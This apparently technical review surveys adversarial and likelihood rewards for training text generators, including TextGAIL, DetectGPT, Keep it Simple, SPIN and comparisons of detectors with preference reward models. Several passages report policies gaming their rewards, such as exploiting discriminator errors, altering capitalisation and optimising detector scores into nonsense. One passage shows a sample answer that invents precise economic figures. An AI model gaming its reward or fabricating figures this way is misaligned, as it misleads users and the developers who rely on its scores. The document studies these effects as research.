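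TextGAIL's policy is GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and its discriminator is RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size that learned to fill in missing words in ordinary text. After a supervised warm-up on part of the data, the two models train alternately.

The discriminator compares two texts for the same prompt, one human and one from the policy. It gives them scores s_h and s_p, and the policy's reward is

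exp(s_p) / (exp(s_p) + exp(s_h)).

Equal scores give a reward of 0.5, and a policy text that scores 2 points lower than the human text gets 0.12, so the same policy text can get a different reward when paired with a different human text. Training the discriminator pushes the human text's share towards 1. For an ideal discriminator, each score would be the log-odds log(h/p) plus a constant for the prompt, which cancels when the two scores are compared.

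Wu, Li and Yu argue that a discriminator that scores one text at a time can't properly reward a sentence that is better than the human one. Comparing the human and generated texts only partly solves this, because training always labels the human text as better. Even if the policy wrote better endings than people do, the discriminator would still be trained to score them lower.

TextGAIL also includes human-written texts in the policy's updates. They make up 30% of each update at the start, and this share declines over time. TextGAIL rescales the rewards for the policy's own texts so that an average one gets about zero, but it gives every human text a fixed reward of 2, as if the policy had written something exceptionally good. This in effect mixes in some supervised training, much as Cho and colleagues and Bosselut and colleagues did with their coherence rewards.

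TextGAIL updates its generator with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses the ratio of a text's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Once this ratio has moved more than 20% in the rewarded direction, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. This limits each step, but many small steps can still add up to a large drift from the starting model. A KL penalty would limit that total drift.

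### Quality and diversity

Wu, Li and Yu trained the system on four tasks and compared it with GPT-2 after supervised training on the same data. In two tasks, the model wrote image captions or news sentences without a prompt. In the other two, it wrote a sentence using three given words or the last sentence of a five-sentence story. For each task, five crowdworkers judged each of 100 pairs of outputs.

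| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred supervised GPT-2 | Couldn't decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image captions | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| News sentences | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Sentence from three words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Story ending | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

Only the differences on the two prompted tasks are statistically significant. Without a prompt, both the judges and the discriminator have to compare two unrelated sentences, which is difficult.

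Diversity didn't collapse under TextGAIL. When both models searched for their most probable story endings, 46.8% of TextGAIL's word pairs were distinct, compared with 41.1% of the supervised model's, though this gap is not much larger than the spread between runs. On the three-word task, the shares were 10.0% and 8.7%, with very little spread. Word overlap with the human answers rose slightly on both tasks.

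The story endings show what the judges probably liked. In one story, Ben gets his driving licence and phones his father, who died in a car accident that day. The supervised model wrote "Ben was happy that his dad was alive", while one of TextGAIL's endings has Ben mourning his father. TextGAIL still wrote a lot of nonsense. Asked to use "climb", "equipment" and "mountain", it produced "mountain with equipment climbing a mountain".

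Wu, Li and Yu also removed parts of the system one at a time on the three-word task. BLEU-2 counts only single words and word pairs.

| Version | Perplexity | BLEU-2 | Distinct word pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full TextGAIL | 14.9 | 16.2 | 9.5% |
| Discriminator not pretrained | 16.9 | 15.1 | 9.1% |
| Discriminator sees one text at a time | 17.3 | 13.7 | 8.4% |
| No PPO | 111.1 | n/a | n/a |
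| No human examples | 132.6 | n/a | n/a |

Removing either pretraining or the paired comparison brought TextGAIL's BLEU-2 below supervised GPT-2's 15.7, and removing the comparison lowered it more. Pretraining alone wasn't enough, since SeqGAN's training method diverged when Wu, Li and Yu applied it to pretrained models.

A new RoBERTa classifier, trained to distinguish generated endings from human ones, was right 94% of the time for the supervised model and 77% for TextGAIL, where chance would be 50%. That is a real improvement, but TextGAIL's endings were still fairly easy to detect. The 77% may also understate how detectable they are, because TextGAIL had trained against the same kind of model. When its discriminator had no pretraining, the classifier was right 95% of the time, so by this measure adversarial training had not made the text more humanlike.

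### What the discriminator had learned

Wu, Li and Yu tested the discriminator on the Story Cloze Test to find out whether it judged sense or only surface features. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced this test, which pairs four-sentence stories with two possible endings. In one story, Tom takes Sheryl to a carnival and gets down on one knee at the Ferris wheel. He proposes in the right ending and wipes mud off his boot in the wrong one. The same crowdworker wrote both endings, and each had to sound sensible by itself. People score 100% because Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept only the cases on which all their raters agreed.

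| Scorer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| RoBERTa trained on the test's own examples | 92.8% |
| TextGAIL's discriminator | 79.1% |
| Probabilities from supervised GPT-2 | 69.6% |
| TextGAIL's discriminator without pretraining | 51.2% |

One plausible explanation is that the discriminator learned commonsense structure from its adversarial training. The policy's endings were fluent and in the right style but often contradicted the story. Detecting that Ben's father is dead, for example, would help the discriminator tell the machine's ending from the human one.

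But the bottom row suggests that most of the knowledge came from pretraining, since the discriminator without it ended up barely above chance even after adversarial training. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting ELECTRA*, also trained a RoBERTa of the same size on only 32 labelled examples and got 81.4%. A model can't learn what getting down on one knee means from 32 unrelated stories, so RoBERTa presumably had most of this knowledge already and needed only to learn the task. A model can learn the task without machine text. Ippolito, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Better Storylines with Sentence-Level Language Models*, trained a small network on top of BERT, an older model of the same type, to pick a story's true next sentence from among other human sentences, and it got 73.0%.

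The adversarial training probably taught the discriminator to apply what it already knew to story endings. One could test this by training the same RoBERTa to distinguish each story's real ending from human endings taken from other stories, instead of from the policy's endings. If it also reached 79%, the contrast with machine text would have added nothing that this test can measure. Wu, Li and Yu don't report this comparison.

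The two headline numbers also need to be read with care, because the test has a known shortcut. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) got 72.4% with a simple classifier that never saw the story. This was possible because people write differently when they have to invent a wrong ending, for example by using more negative words such as "hates". Their classifier was trained on labelled right and wrong endings, unlike TextGAIL's discriminator. But they also found that the original endings of such stories, which were TextGAIL's human examples, differ more in style from the wrong endings than from the right ones. A discriminator that had learned the style of original endings could therefore favour the right ones without using the plot. The near-chance result without pretraining is some evidence against this, although a pretrained model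 might detect subtler differences in style.

*Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a new version of the test with weaker shortcuts, and the best earlier system's score fell from 77.6% to 60.8%. Wu, Li and Yu don't report results on this version or with the story hidden, so it's unclear how much of the 79.1% depends on understanding the story.

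The 69.6% for GPT-2 is not a firm baseline either. A larger GPT-2 with similar training got only 59.9% in Ippolito and colleagues' tests. The scoring method matters a lot, since some endings contain common words and are likely after any story. Schwartz and colleagues raised a small language model's accuracy from 55% to 67.7% by dividing each ending's probability after the story by its probability without the story. Coherence scorers learn the same ratio from mismatched pairs. GPT-2 might have closed some of the gap with this correction.

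### Choosing an ending and rewarding one

Even a perfect score on this test would be weak evidence that the discriminator works well as a reward. People wrote both endings, but in training the discriminator has to score whatever the policy writes, including texts that no person would produce. Like Krishna and colleagues' scorers, it may judge human text well and still judge machine text poorly.

Picking one of two endings is also much easier than finding a good one among many. Ippolito and colleagues added a training objective that raised their model's Story Cloze accuracy from 68.8% to 73.0%. But when the same kind of model had to find the true ending among about 98,000 candidates, the added objective reduced how often it ranked the true ending in the top ten, from 6.2% to 3.4%. Reinforcement learning is closer to this second task, except that the policy can also generate new candidates.

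A discriminator with 79% accuracy prefers the wrong ending about one time in five. Those errors only lower the score on a test, but the policy can exploit them in training. One could measure this exploitation by collecting endings from several stages of training and checking whether readers like the ones with the highest rewards.

Crowdworkers preferred TextGAIL's story endings, which is indirect evidence that the reward still favoured better writing when training stopped. But the optimisation was fairly gentle, because human examples kept pulling the policy back towards real text and, for the comparison, Wu, Li and Yu stopped training once TextGAIL's perplexity matched the supervised model's. A longer run with fewer human examples would have been a much harder test of the discriminator.

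## Likelihood scores as the judge of human writing

TextGAIL trains a second model to provide its reward. A likelihood score takes much less compute, because any language model already assigns a probability to every word of a text. Some researchers reward high likelihood because they want fluent text, while others treat it as a sign that a machine wrote the text.

### Turning word probabilities into a score

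The table compares two ways to continue a hotel review that begins with "The room was". The probabilities are invented, and each is the probability of a word given the words before it. A word's rank is its place in the model's list of possible next words, ordered from most to least likely.

| | "clean and very comfortable" | "clean and vaguely haunted" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word probabilities | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.0002, 0.001 |
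| Word ranks | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 900, 150 |
| Average log-probability | −1.38 | −4.43 |
| Average log-rank | 0.17 | 2.95 |
| Average log-probability of slight rewrites | −1.80 | −4.40 |
| Perturbation score | 0.42 | −0.03 |

The average log-probability is the mean of the natural logarithms of the word probabilities, so values nearer zero mean more predictable text. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to minus this average, which gives 4 for the first continuation and 84 for the second. The average log-rank uses ranks instead of probabilities, and low values mean predictable text. *GLTR* (2019) presents a tool that colours each word by its rank. In one text by GPT-2, almost every word ranked near the top.

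Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared a text with slight rewrites of itself. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) sums up their method as perturb, score and compare. A second model blanks out pairs of words until 15% of the text is gone and fills the gaps with words of its own. After up to 100 such rewrites, the perturbation score is

log-probability of the text − mean log-probability of its rewrites.

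A model's own text tends to sit at a local peak of the model's probabilities, so almost any change makes it less likely. Changes to a human text can raise or lower its probability, so the score is near zero. In practice, the score was also divided by the standard deviation across the rewrites.

The next table gives the chance that each score ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, averaged over five language models. Guessing would give 0.5.

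| Score | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average log-probability | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Average log-rank | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Perturbation score | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Each model scored its own texts in this test. Detection got worse when Mitchell and colleagues used a different model to score the texts, so a text's score depends on which model computes it.

### Why likelihood points both ways

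Both uses make sense for the texts people usually apply them to. A weak policy produces ungrammatical or incoherent sentences, to which a good language model assigns low probability, so raising the likelihood improves them. A detector mostly deals with text that is already fluent, and it can recognize machine text there because machines keep choosing probable words, whereas people regularly choose improbable ones.

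In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured where human writing lies between these extremes. They had GPT-2 continue web pages using several methods of picking words, then computed the perplexity of the results under the same model. Beam search looks for the continuation with the highest total probability. Pure sampling draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, and nucleus sampling does the same after discarding the least likely words.

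| Text | Perplexity | Passages that end in a loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.9% |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest words | 6.88 | 0.8% |
| Human | 12.38 | 0.3% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.4% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.2% |

Pushing likelihood up leads to repetition. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, so a reward for high likelihood would favour repetitive text. They suspect that the gap between human text and the most probable text is a property of language, because people avoid stating the obvious, in which case a better language model wouldn't close it.

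Pushing likelihood down produces text like that of pure sampling, which in one example invents a species called "umidauda". Detection scores have the same weakness when used as rewards. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) found that detector scores were easy to raise by training, and that under a weak KL penalty the best-scoring text was nonsense. The perturbation score probably can't prevent this, because most rewrites of a nonsensical text make it more probable, which gives the text a low score, as with human writing.

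A reward for matching the human average instead would be easy to earn with text unlike human writing. If half the words in a text form a predictable loop with a perplexity of 1.5, and the other half are erratic, with a perplexity of about 100, the text's overall perplexity is about 12, like that of the human text.

The direction of the difference also varies between studies. In the table above, pure samples are less probable than human text. Mitchell and colleagues also used pure sampling, but their machine texts were usually more probable than the human ones. The results probably differ because the studies used different human text. Holtzman and colleagues took theirs from the web collection used to train GPT-2, whereas Mitchell and colleagues used news, encyclopedia paragraphs and amateur stories, which GPT-2 and its relatives probably predict less well. A perfect model of human writing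 would give human text and its own samples the same average likelihood.

### *Keep it Simple* and its two fluency scores

*Keep it Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) used a likelihood score as part of the reward for training a version of GPT-2 to rewrite news paragraphs in plainer English. The model learned from the reward alone. The researchers used professionally simplified articles only to set thresholds and test the result.

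The reward multiplies these parts together:

| Part | What earns a high score |
| --- | --- |
| Simpler sentences | The reading grade drops by a set amount, such as 3.1 grades for a tenth-grade paragraph |
| Simpler words | The new words are more common than the ones they replace |
| Language-model fluency | The rewrite is about as probable as the original |
| Discriminator fluency | A classifier takes the rewrite for an original news paragraph |
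| Salience | Another model can fill in blanks in the original after reading the rewrite |
| Length check | The rewrite is 0.6 to 1.5 times as long as the original |
| Accuracy check | The rewrite mentions no names or other entities missing from the original |

The two checks score either 0 or 1, and the five graded parts range from 0 to 1. Multiplying the scores makes it hard to offset a low score on one part with high scores on the others. If both checks pass and all five graded parts score 0.9, the reward is 0.59. If one of those parts falls to 0.1, the reward falls to 0.07, whereas the average of the five would fall only from 0.9 to 0.74.

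The language-model part compares average log-probabilities, written LM:

fluency = 1 − (LM(original) − LM(rewrite)) / 1.3,

cut off at 0 and 1. If the original averages −3.0 and the rewrite −3.65, the score is 0.5. A rewrite at least as probable as the original gets the full score. This is a sensible design, because the policy gains nothing by becoming more predictable than the human text in front of it.

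The policy could still exploit the score's flaws because the score is frozen. Laban and colleagues give altered capitalisation as an example, but they don't report how often this happened or how much reward it earned.

To fix this, the developers added a co-trained discriminator, a RoBERTa classifier that outputs the probability that a paragraph is an original. The original paragraphs and the policy's rewrites go into a buffer. Once the buffer holds 2,000 samples, the developers reset the classifier to plain RoBERTa and train it for five passes over 90% of them, testing it on the remaining 10% after each pass. The best of the five versions supplies the reward until the buffer is full again. Because of the reset, each new discriminator learns only from recent rewrites, so a trick that the policy has dropped could in principle work again.

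The reference distribution here is ordinary news prose, not human simplifications, so short sentences and common words are evidence that the policy wrote a paragraph. A perfect discriminator would penalise the policy for simplifying, and the other parts of the reward have to outweigh that penalty. They do prevent the policy from copying the original, since a copy introduces no simpler words and so gets a reward of zero.

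For each paragraph, the policy wrote eight rewrites, and the update was essentially GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The loss had no KL penalty, so the reward had to keep the text readable.

### Results and ablations

On 500 test paragraphs, the trained model scored 0.709 on SARI, which compares a rewrite with both the original and a human simplification. The best competing system scored 0.677. On a measure of reading level that was not part of the reward, 72% of the trained model's rewrites were easier than the originals, compared with 79% of the human simplifications.

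Laban and colleagues also tested whether the rewrites helped readers. Crowdworkers read four short news stories and answered questions about each, and they had to resubmit until every answer was right. They took an average of 174 seconds with the original texts, 163 with human simplifications and 143 with the model's, which was 18% less than with the originals.

The model's texts were also 13% shorter. After a correction for length, readers were only 1.06 times as fast with them as with the originals, compared with 1.15 times for the human simplifications. This correction is probably too harsh, because it assumes that the time needed is proportional to length, and the two were barely correlated in this experiment (0.09). The texts also contain errors that the fluency scores did not prevent. One original had 54 of 70 planned library camps taking place virtually, but the model wrote that "54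 were held mostly".

The ablations removed one group of rewards at a time.

| Reward | SARI | BLEU | Easier to read | Salience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 0.709 | 0.526 | 72% | 0.636 |
| Without both fluency parts | 0.718 | 0.611 | 95% | 0.901 |
| Without salience | 0.695 | 0.591 | 65% | 0.701 |
| Without simplicity | 0.672 | 0.617 | 23% | 0.809 |

The model without fluency rewards scores best of the four on these measures, even though its text is a string of fragments, such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". Laban and colleagues rightly blame the automatic measures. The result shows that the policy needed some reward for fluency, but because they removed both fluency parts together, it doesn't show whether the discriminator added anything to the language-model score. The only support for retraining is therefore their remark about capitalisation, which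 is plausible but not backed by numbers. Likelihood rewards have stayed in use, and the developers of Turing-RL later tried a log-probability reward for simulated users.

### A ratio of likelihoods as the discriminator

Likelihood becomes much more informative when one divides it by another likelihood. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, built a training method called SPIN on this idea. It starts from a model that has already been through SFT, and a set of prompts with target answers. In each round, the current model answers the prompts, and a new version trains to tell the target answers from these. The new version's score for an answer is

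score = λ log(p_new / p_old),

where p_old is the answer's probability under the model that wrote this round's answers, p_new is its probability under the version in training, and λ is a fixed weight. An answer scores high only if training has made it more likely than before. A bland answer that was always likely gets no credit for that.

The loss for each pair of answers is

log(1 + exp(score of the model's own answer − score of the target answer)).

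Before training, both scores are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With λ = 1, doubling the probability of the target answer and halving that of the model's own answer reduces the loss to 0.22. SPIN uses the DPO loss with the target answer always preferred, so it needs no judge.

It doesn't need a separate generator either. The policy that maximises this score under a KL penalty of weight λ towards the old model is p_new itself. Training the discriminator therefore also produces the generator that writes the next round's answers.

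### Why SPIN stops at the target answers

Suppose the old model's distribution already matches h, the distribution of the target data. Each pair of answers is then equally likely to occur with the two sides swapped. If a change to the model widens the gap between the scores in one pair, it narrows the gap by the same amount in the swapped pair. Because the loss is convex, the narrowing raises it by at least as much as the widening lowers it, so leaving the model unchanged minimizes the loss. Chen and colleagues prove that if the old model differs from h, some change reduces the loss for a small enough λ.

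This doesn't guarantee that training gets there. If every round reached its optimum, the new policy would be proportional to p_old^(1 − 1/λ) · h^(1/λ), the formula for a KL penalty of weight λ with a frozen discriminator. Each round would then multiply the log-ratio between h and the policy by 1 − 1/λ, apart from a normalising constant, so the policy would converge to h only if λ were above 0.5. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for the first three rounds, which would make the log-ratio nine times larger each time and reverse its sign. Presumably this didn't happen because they used a very low learning rate and only two passes over the data per round, so no round got near its optimum. For the last round they raised λ to 5, at which even a round that reached its optimum would shrink the log-ratio by a fifth.

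They tested SPIN on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, using 50,000 prompts from its own SFT data.

| Model | Average of six benchmarks | Maths problems | Avoiding common falsehoods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr after SFT | 58.1 | 26.8 | 43.7 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.2 | 25.9 | 44.4 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.8 | 35.1 | 49.2 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 55.2 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 54.9 |
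| DPO with 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 | 61.3 | 33.4 | 55.2 |

On MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 by the third round. SPIN clearly improved the model more than further SFT on the same data did. But none of these benchmarks measures how hard it is to tell the model's answers from the target answers.

A sample answer suggests that some of the imitation was superficial. One prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The target answer opens with a disclaimer about having no current data and gives no figures. By the third round, the model's answer also opened with a disclaimer about its data, but then gave precise growth rates for Horsham and the region.

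### Later repairs to SPIN

Two papers by overlapping teams found that SPIN's gains don't last. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral, Zephyr's base model, in *SPACE*. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Zephyr in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, where their own method is called T-SPIN. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks, but not the same ten for both models.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
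| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPIN on Mistral | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| SPACE on Mistral | 48.4 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| SPIN on Zephyr | 38.6 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| T-SPIN on Zephyr | 38.6 | 39.8 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 |

SPIN's average falls by less than a point after its peak, but on maths problems the Mistral model dropped from 40.3 to 34.7.

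Both papers attribute the peak and subsequent decline to the loss function. When the model's answer is identical to the target answer, the two scores cancel and the loss is constant, so it favors no policy over another. This is true of a single pair, but two models with the same distribution can still produce different answers on a given occasion. For such pairs, the proof by Chen and colleagues shows that leaving the model unchanged is best. Overshoot from a small λ could explain the peak and decline equally well.

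In the *SPACE* experiments, SPIN made the target answers less probable during training. The gap between their scores and those of the model's own answers grew only because the model's own answers lost probability faster. SPIN's loss depends only on this gap, so it can fall even when the target answers become less probable.

SPACE fixes the problem by scoring the two kinds of answer separately. It trains an ordinary classifier whose output is

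D = p_new / (p_new + p_old).

This is the formula for a perfect discriminator with p_new in place of h, so the loss is lowest when p_new equals h. In the experiments, the target answers became more probable, as expected.

T-SPIN addresses a different mismatch, between an answer's score and its likelihood. Suppose training raises a target answer's probability from 1 to 2 in 10,000 and lowers that of the model's own answer from 100 to 90 in 10,000. The target answer now has the higher score, but the model is still 45 times more likely to write its own answer. With SPIN, the target answer had the higher score but the lower likelihood in nearly half the samples. T-SPIN therefore drops p_old and uses the log-probability under the new model as the score. It also adds a weaker term that ranks the current model's answers above those of the original model.

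This change does better on the benchmarks, but it removes the guarantee that training stops once the policy matches the target data. With the main term alone, the ideal next policy is proportional to h/p_old. Once p_old equals h, that ratio is the same for every text, so the ideal policy would produce all texts equally often, including nonsense. The short training rounds presumably keep T-SPIN far from this point.

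*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) keeps the ratio but trains each new version of the policy against up to three earlier ones, which should make swings back and forth between rounds less likely.

None of these changes lets the policy surpass its target data by design. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that SPIN, like TextGAIL, is a form of adversarial imitation learning, and that the data it imitates limit how well it can perform. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the field, likewise describes SPIN's goal as a policy that performs at the level of the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and attribute it to the human source of the data. In their experiments, however, the target answers came from UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million dialogues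 generated with OpenAI's Turbo models, so the discriminator was learning to distinguish one model's text from another's.

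## Text detectors and preference models compared on the same writing

Developers of chat assistants usually train on a reward that estimates which of two answers a person would choose, rather than on a discriminator's score. The two rewards often disagree on text written by assistants, though they would agree if people generally chose the more humanlike answer.

### Two labels for the same pair of answers

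To build a preference reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model learns to score each answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which TextGAIL also uses, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31.

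Preference models differ from TextGAIL's discriminator only in their labels. In TextGAIL the human text always counts as the winner, while for a preference model the winner is whichever answer people chose. Suppose someone asks how to remove a stripped screw. A person replies "drill it out lol", and an assistant describes several methods, starting with the least destructive. Labelling by humanlikeness would make the first answer the winner, but most people with a stripped screw would presumably choose the second.

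The two labels agree when the machine writes badly, as GPT-2 did in many of its story endings.

### Reward models that work as detectors

Lee, Tack and Shin found in *ReMoDetect* (2024) that a preference reward model can detect machine text without being trained to do so. They used an existing reward model with 500 million parameters to score stories by people and by GPT-4. GPT-4's stories usually scored higher, and the scores distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 92.8%.

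The DetectGPT comparison uses AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. Guessing would give 50%. On the same stories, average log-probability got 85.5% and Fast-DetectGPT, a stronger likelihood-based detector, got 96.1%.

Lee and colleagues then trained the reward model further on questions that both people and ChatGPT had answered, always labelling ChatGPT's answer as the preferred one. TextGAIL's discriminator uses the opposite labels. They also had a language model rephrase half of each human answer, and trained the reward model to rank these mixed texts between the human and ChatGPT answers. To preserve what the reward model had already learned about preferences, they penalised changes in its scores on the original preference data. The AUROC on GPT-4's stories rose to 98.8%.

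The original reward model did relatively well on stories. Its AUROC for GPT-4's text averaged 79.0% across stories, news and biomedical answers, so news and biomedical answers must have averaged about 72%. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it caught 16.7% of GPT-4's texts, compared with 77.0% after the further training. Lee and colleagues suggest that assistant training may focus more on common kinds of writing than on expert ones.

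The choice of reward model also matters. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several reward models on text from four assistants in a range of domains.

| Score | AUROC across domains |
| --- | --- |
| Reward model that Lee and colleagues started from | 73.1% |
| The same model after their further training | 92.0% |
| Reward model based on Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% |
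| Reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B | 45.5% |
| Ratio of tuned to base probability, Llama 3.2 1B | 98.0% |
| Ratio of tuned to base probability, Gemma 2 2B | 84.7% |

The reward models in the third and fourth rows do well on a preference benchmark, but they barely separate human from machine text, and one of them slightly favours human text. So preference rewards don't always favour assistant text, though the reward model Lee and colleagues used clearly does.

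### When the two rewards are exact opposites

The last two rows of the table use a score that needs no reward model. A base model is a language model that has learned to continue text but has had no training as an assistant. Liu and colleagues take a base model and its tuned version, and compute

score = log(p_tuned / p_base),

where the two probabilities are those that the models give to the text. By the DPO formula, this score estimates the reward that the assistant training implicitly maximised, up to scale and a constant.

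A perfect discriminator between human text and the tuned model's text has log-odds of log(h / p_tuned). If the base model wrote exactly as people do, p_base would equal h, and these log-odds would be Liu and colleagues' score with the sign reversed. A text that the assistant training had made eight times as likely would then get +2.08 from their score and −2.08 from the discriminator.

If developers then trained this assistant on the discriminator's log-odds, with the discriminator frozen and a KL weight of 1, the policy would end at h, which in this idealised case is the base model. The humanlikeness reward would undo all of the assistant training, including whatever made the answers useful.

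Real base models only approximate human writing, so the cancellation is never exact. But the score from one small Llama pair worked well on text from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta models, which suggests that assistant training changes writing in similar ways across developers. A reward for looking human would discourage those changes.

### Machine origin or assistant style

That argument assumes that detectors respond to traces of assistant training. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*. They had a base model and its tuned version continue the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages, mostly news, abstracts, books and encyclopedia articles. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, then scored only the continuations. The table gives the average probability of human authorship.

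| Model that wrote the continuation | GPTZero | Pangram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The gap was similar for Qwen3-8B, and it remained when the opening sentence came from a machine. Xu and colleagues restored much of the lost humanlikeness by training the tuned models further on ordinary educational web pages, without a detector.

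Machine origin can't explain these results, because a machine wrote every continuation. The detectors apparently respond to the style of tuned assistants. However, the experiment only covers continuing a passage and doesn't show how a base model's answers to questions would score.

A detector can still learn to recognise text from base models if it is trained on some. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) trained BERT classifiers on samples from GPT-2, which had no assistant training. They also went through ten examples with university students, then asked them to judge the same kinds of text. The table shows accuracy on passages of about 190 tokens, where guessing would give 50%.

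| How GPT-2 chose its words | BERT | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the 40 likeliest words | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus sampling | 81% | 77% |
| Pure sampling | 79% | 71% |

The machine-written text that people found hardest to detect was the easiest for the classifier. Students noticed contradictions and false statements, which come from unlikely words. Limiting GPT-2 to the 40 most likely next words removes many of these errors but makes common words far too frequent, which a classifier detects easily.

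Each classifier's accuracy also depended heavily on the samples it was trained on. The one trained on text generated by choosing each word from the 40 most likely was right only 44% of the time on text sampled without that limit, which is worse than guessing. GPTZero and Pangram may similarly miss text from base models if most of the machine text they were trained on came from assistants.

A policy trained with a detector as its reward can score higher by correcting its word frequencies while leaving in contradictions that any attentive reader would notice.

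In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) looked for the cues behind such failures. They trained small classifiers on text from seven language models and measured 80 linguistic features. Accuracy was nearly perfect on text like the training data, but fell as low as 57% when a classifier trained on scientific abstracts was tested on news. They then checked which features had changed most between training and test data when accuracy fell.

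Across different language models, one type of classifier's accuracy correlated most strongly with the use of past tenses (0.42), and the other type's with the use of the pronoun "it" (0.39). No single feature explained all the failures. These correlations don't prove that the classifiers used those cues. But if different detectors do rely on different cues, a policy that learns to satisfy one may not look any more human to another.

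Xia and colleagues had also removed headings, bullet points and openers such as "Certainly!" from the machine text, so the classifiers' high accuracy on familiar text came from less obvious features. The experiment can't separate assistant style from machine origin because all seven models were tuned.

### Does preference training make text easier to detect?

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability of LLM-Generated Texts*, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) compared the base Llama-7B model with versions of it after supervised fine-tuning and after further reinforcement learning on a preference reward. One set of models was trained to follow instructions and the other to answer questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums.

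In the table, the win rate is how often a GPT-4-based judge preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo on 805 instructions. The other columns give the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero, in that order.

| Version | Win rate | Detection on instructions | Detection on forum questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 1.1% | 68% / 59% | 91% / 71% |
| After SFT | 9.4% | 80% / 70% | 89% / 82% |
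| After preference training | 20.6% | 91% / 81% | 84% / 72% |

On instructions, quality and detectability rose together. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model wrote "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus." The final model gave a suitable pH range, recommended organic material and added advice on watering and sunlight. Its answer is more useful to most people. It is also much longer, and both detectors generally did better on longer outputs.

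Preference training made the answers to the forum questions harder to detect as machine-written. It did not clearly improve them, since their word overlap with the human answers fell slightly.

The source of the training data may explain the difference. For the instruction task, an OpenAI model wrote the example answers, and language models that imitated people supplied the preferences. For the forum task, people wrote the answers and readers voted on them. Xu and Zubiaga suggest that exposure to machine-written text could have made the instruction models easier to detect. If so, learning from preferences doesn't necessarily make text look more machine-written, and the effect depends largely on who or what produced the text and the preferences.

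The experiment is too small to settle this. Each detection test used only 100 human and 100 machine texts. In the instruction task, the human texts were answers to biomedical questions while the machine texts covered many subjects, so a detector could have told them apart by subject.

### Discriminators on tests of ability

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a discriminator directly on language benchmarks in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper. The discriminator estimated the probability that a person wrote each token. A third of its training texts were human, a third came from a language model with 13 billion parameters, and a third began as human text and switched to the model's partway through.

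They drew 100 answers to each prompt in Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and ranked them by the discriminator's average score. Ranking them by the language model's own probabilities worked much better. The discriminator seemed able to identify poor machine text, but using it led to no promising improvement on the benchmarks.

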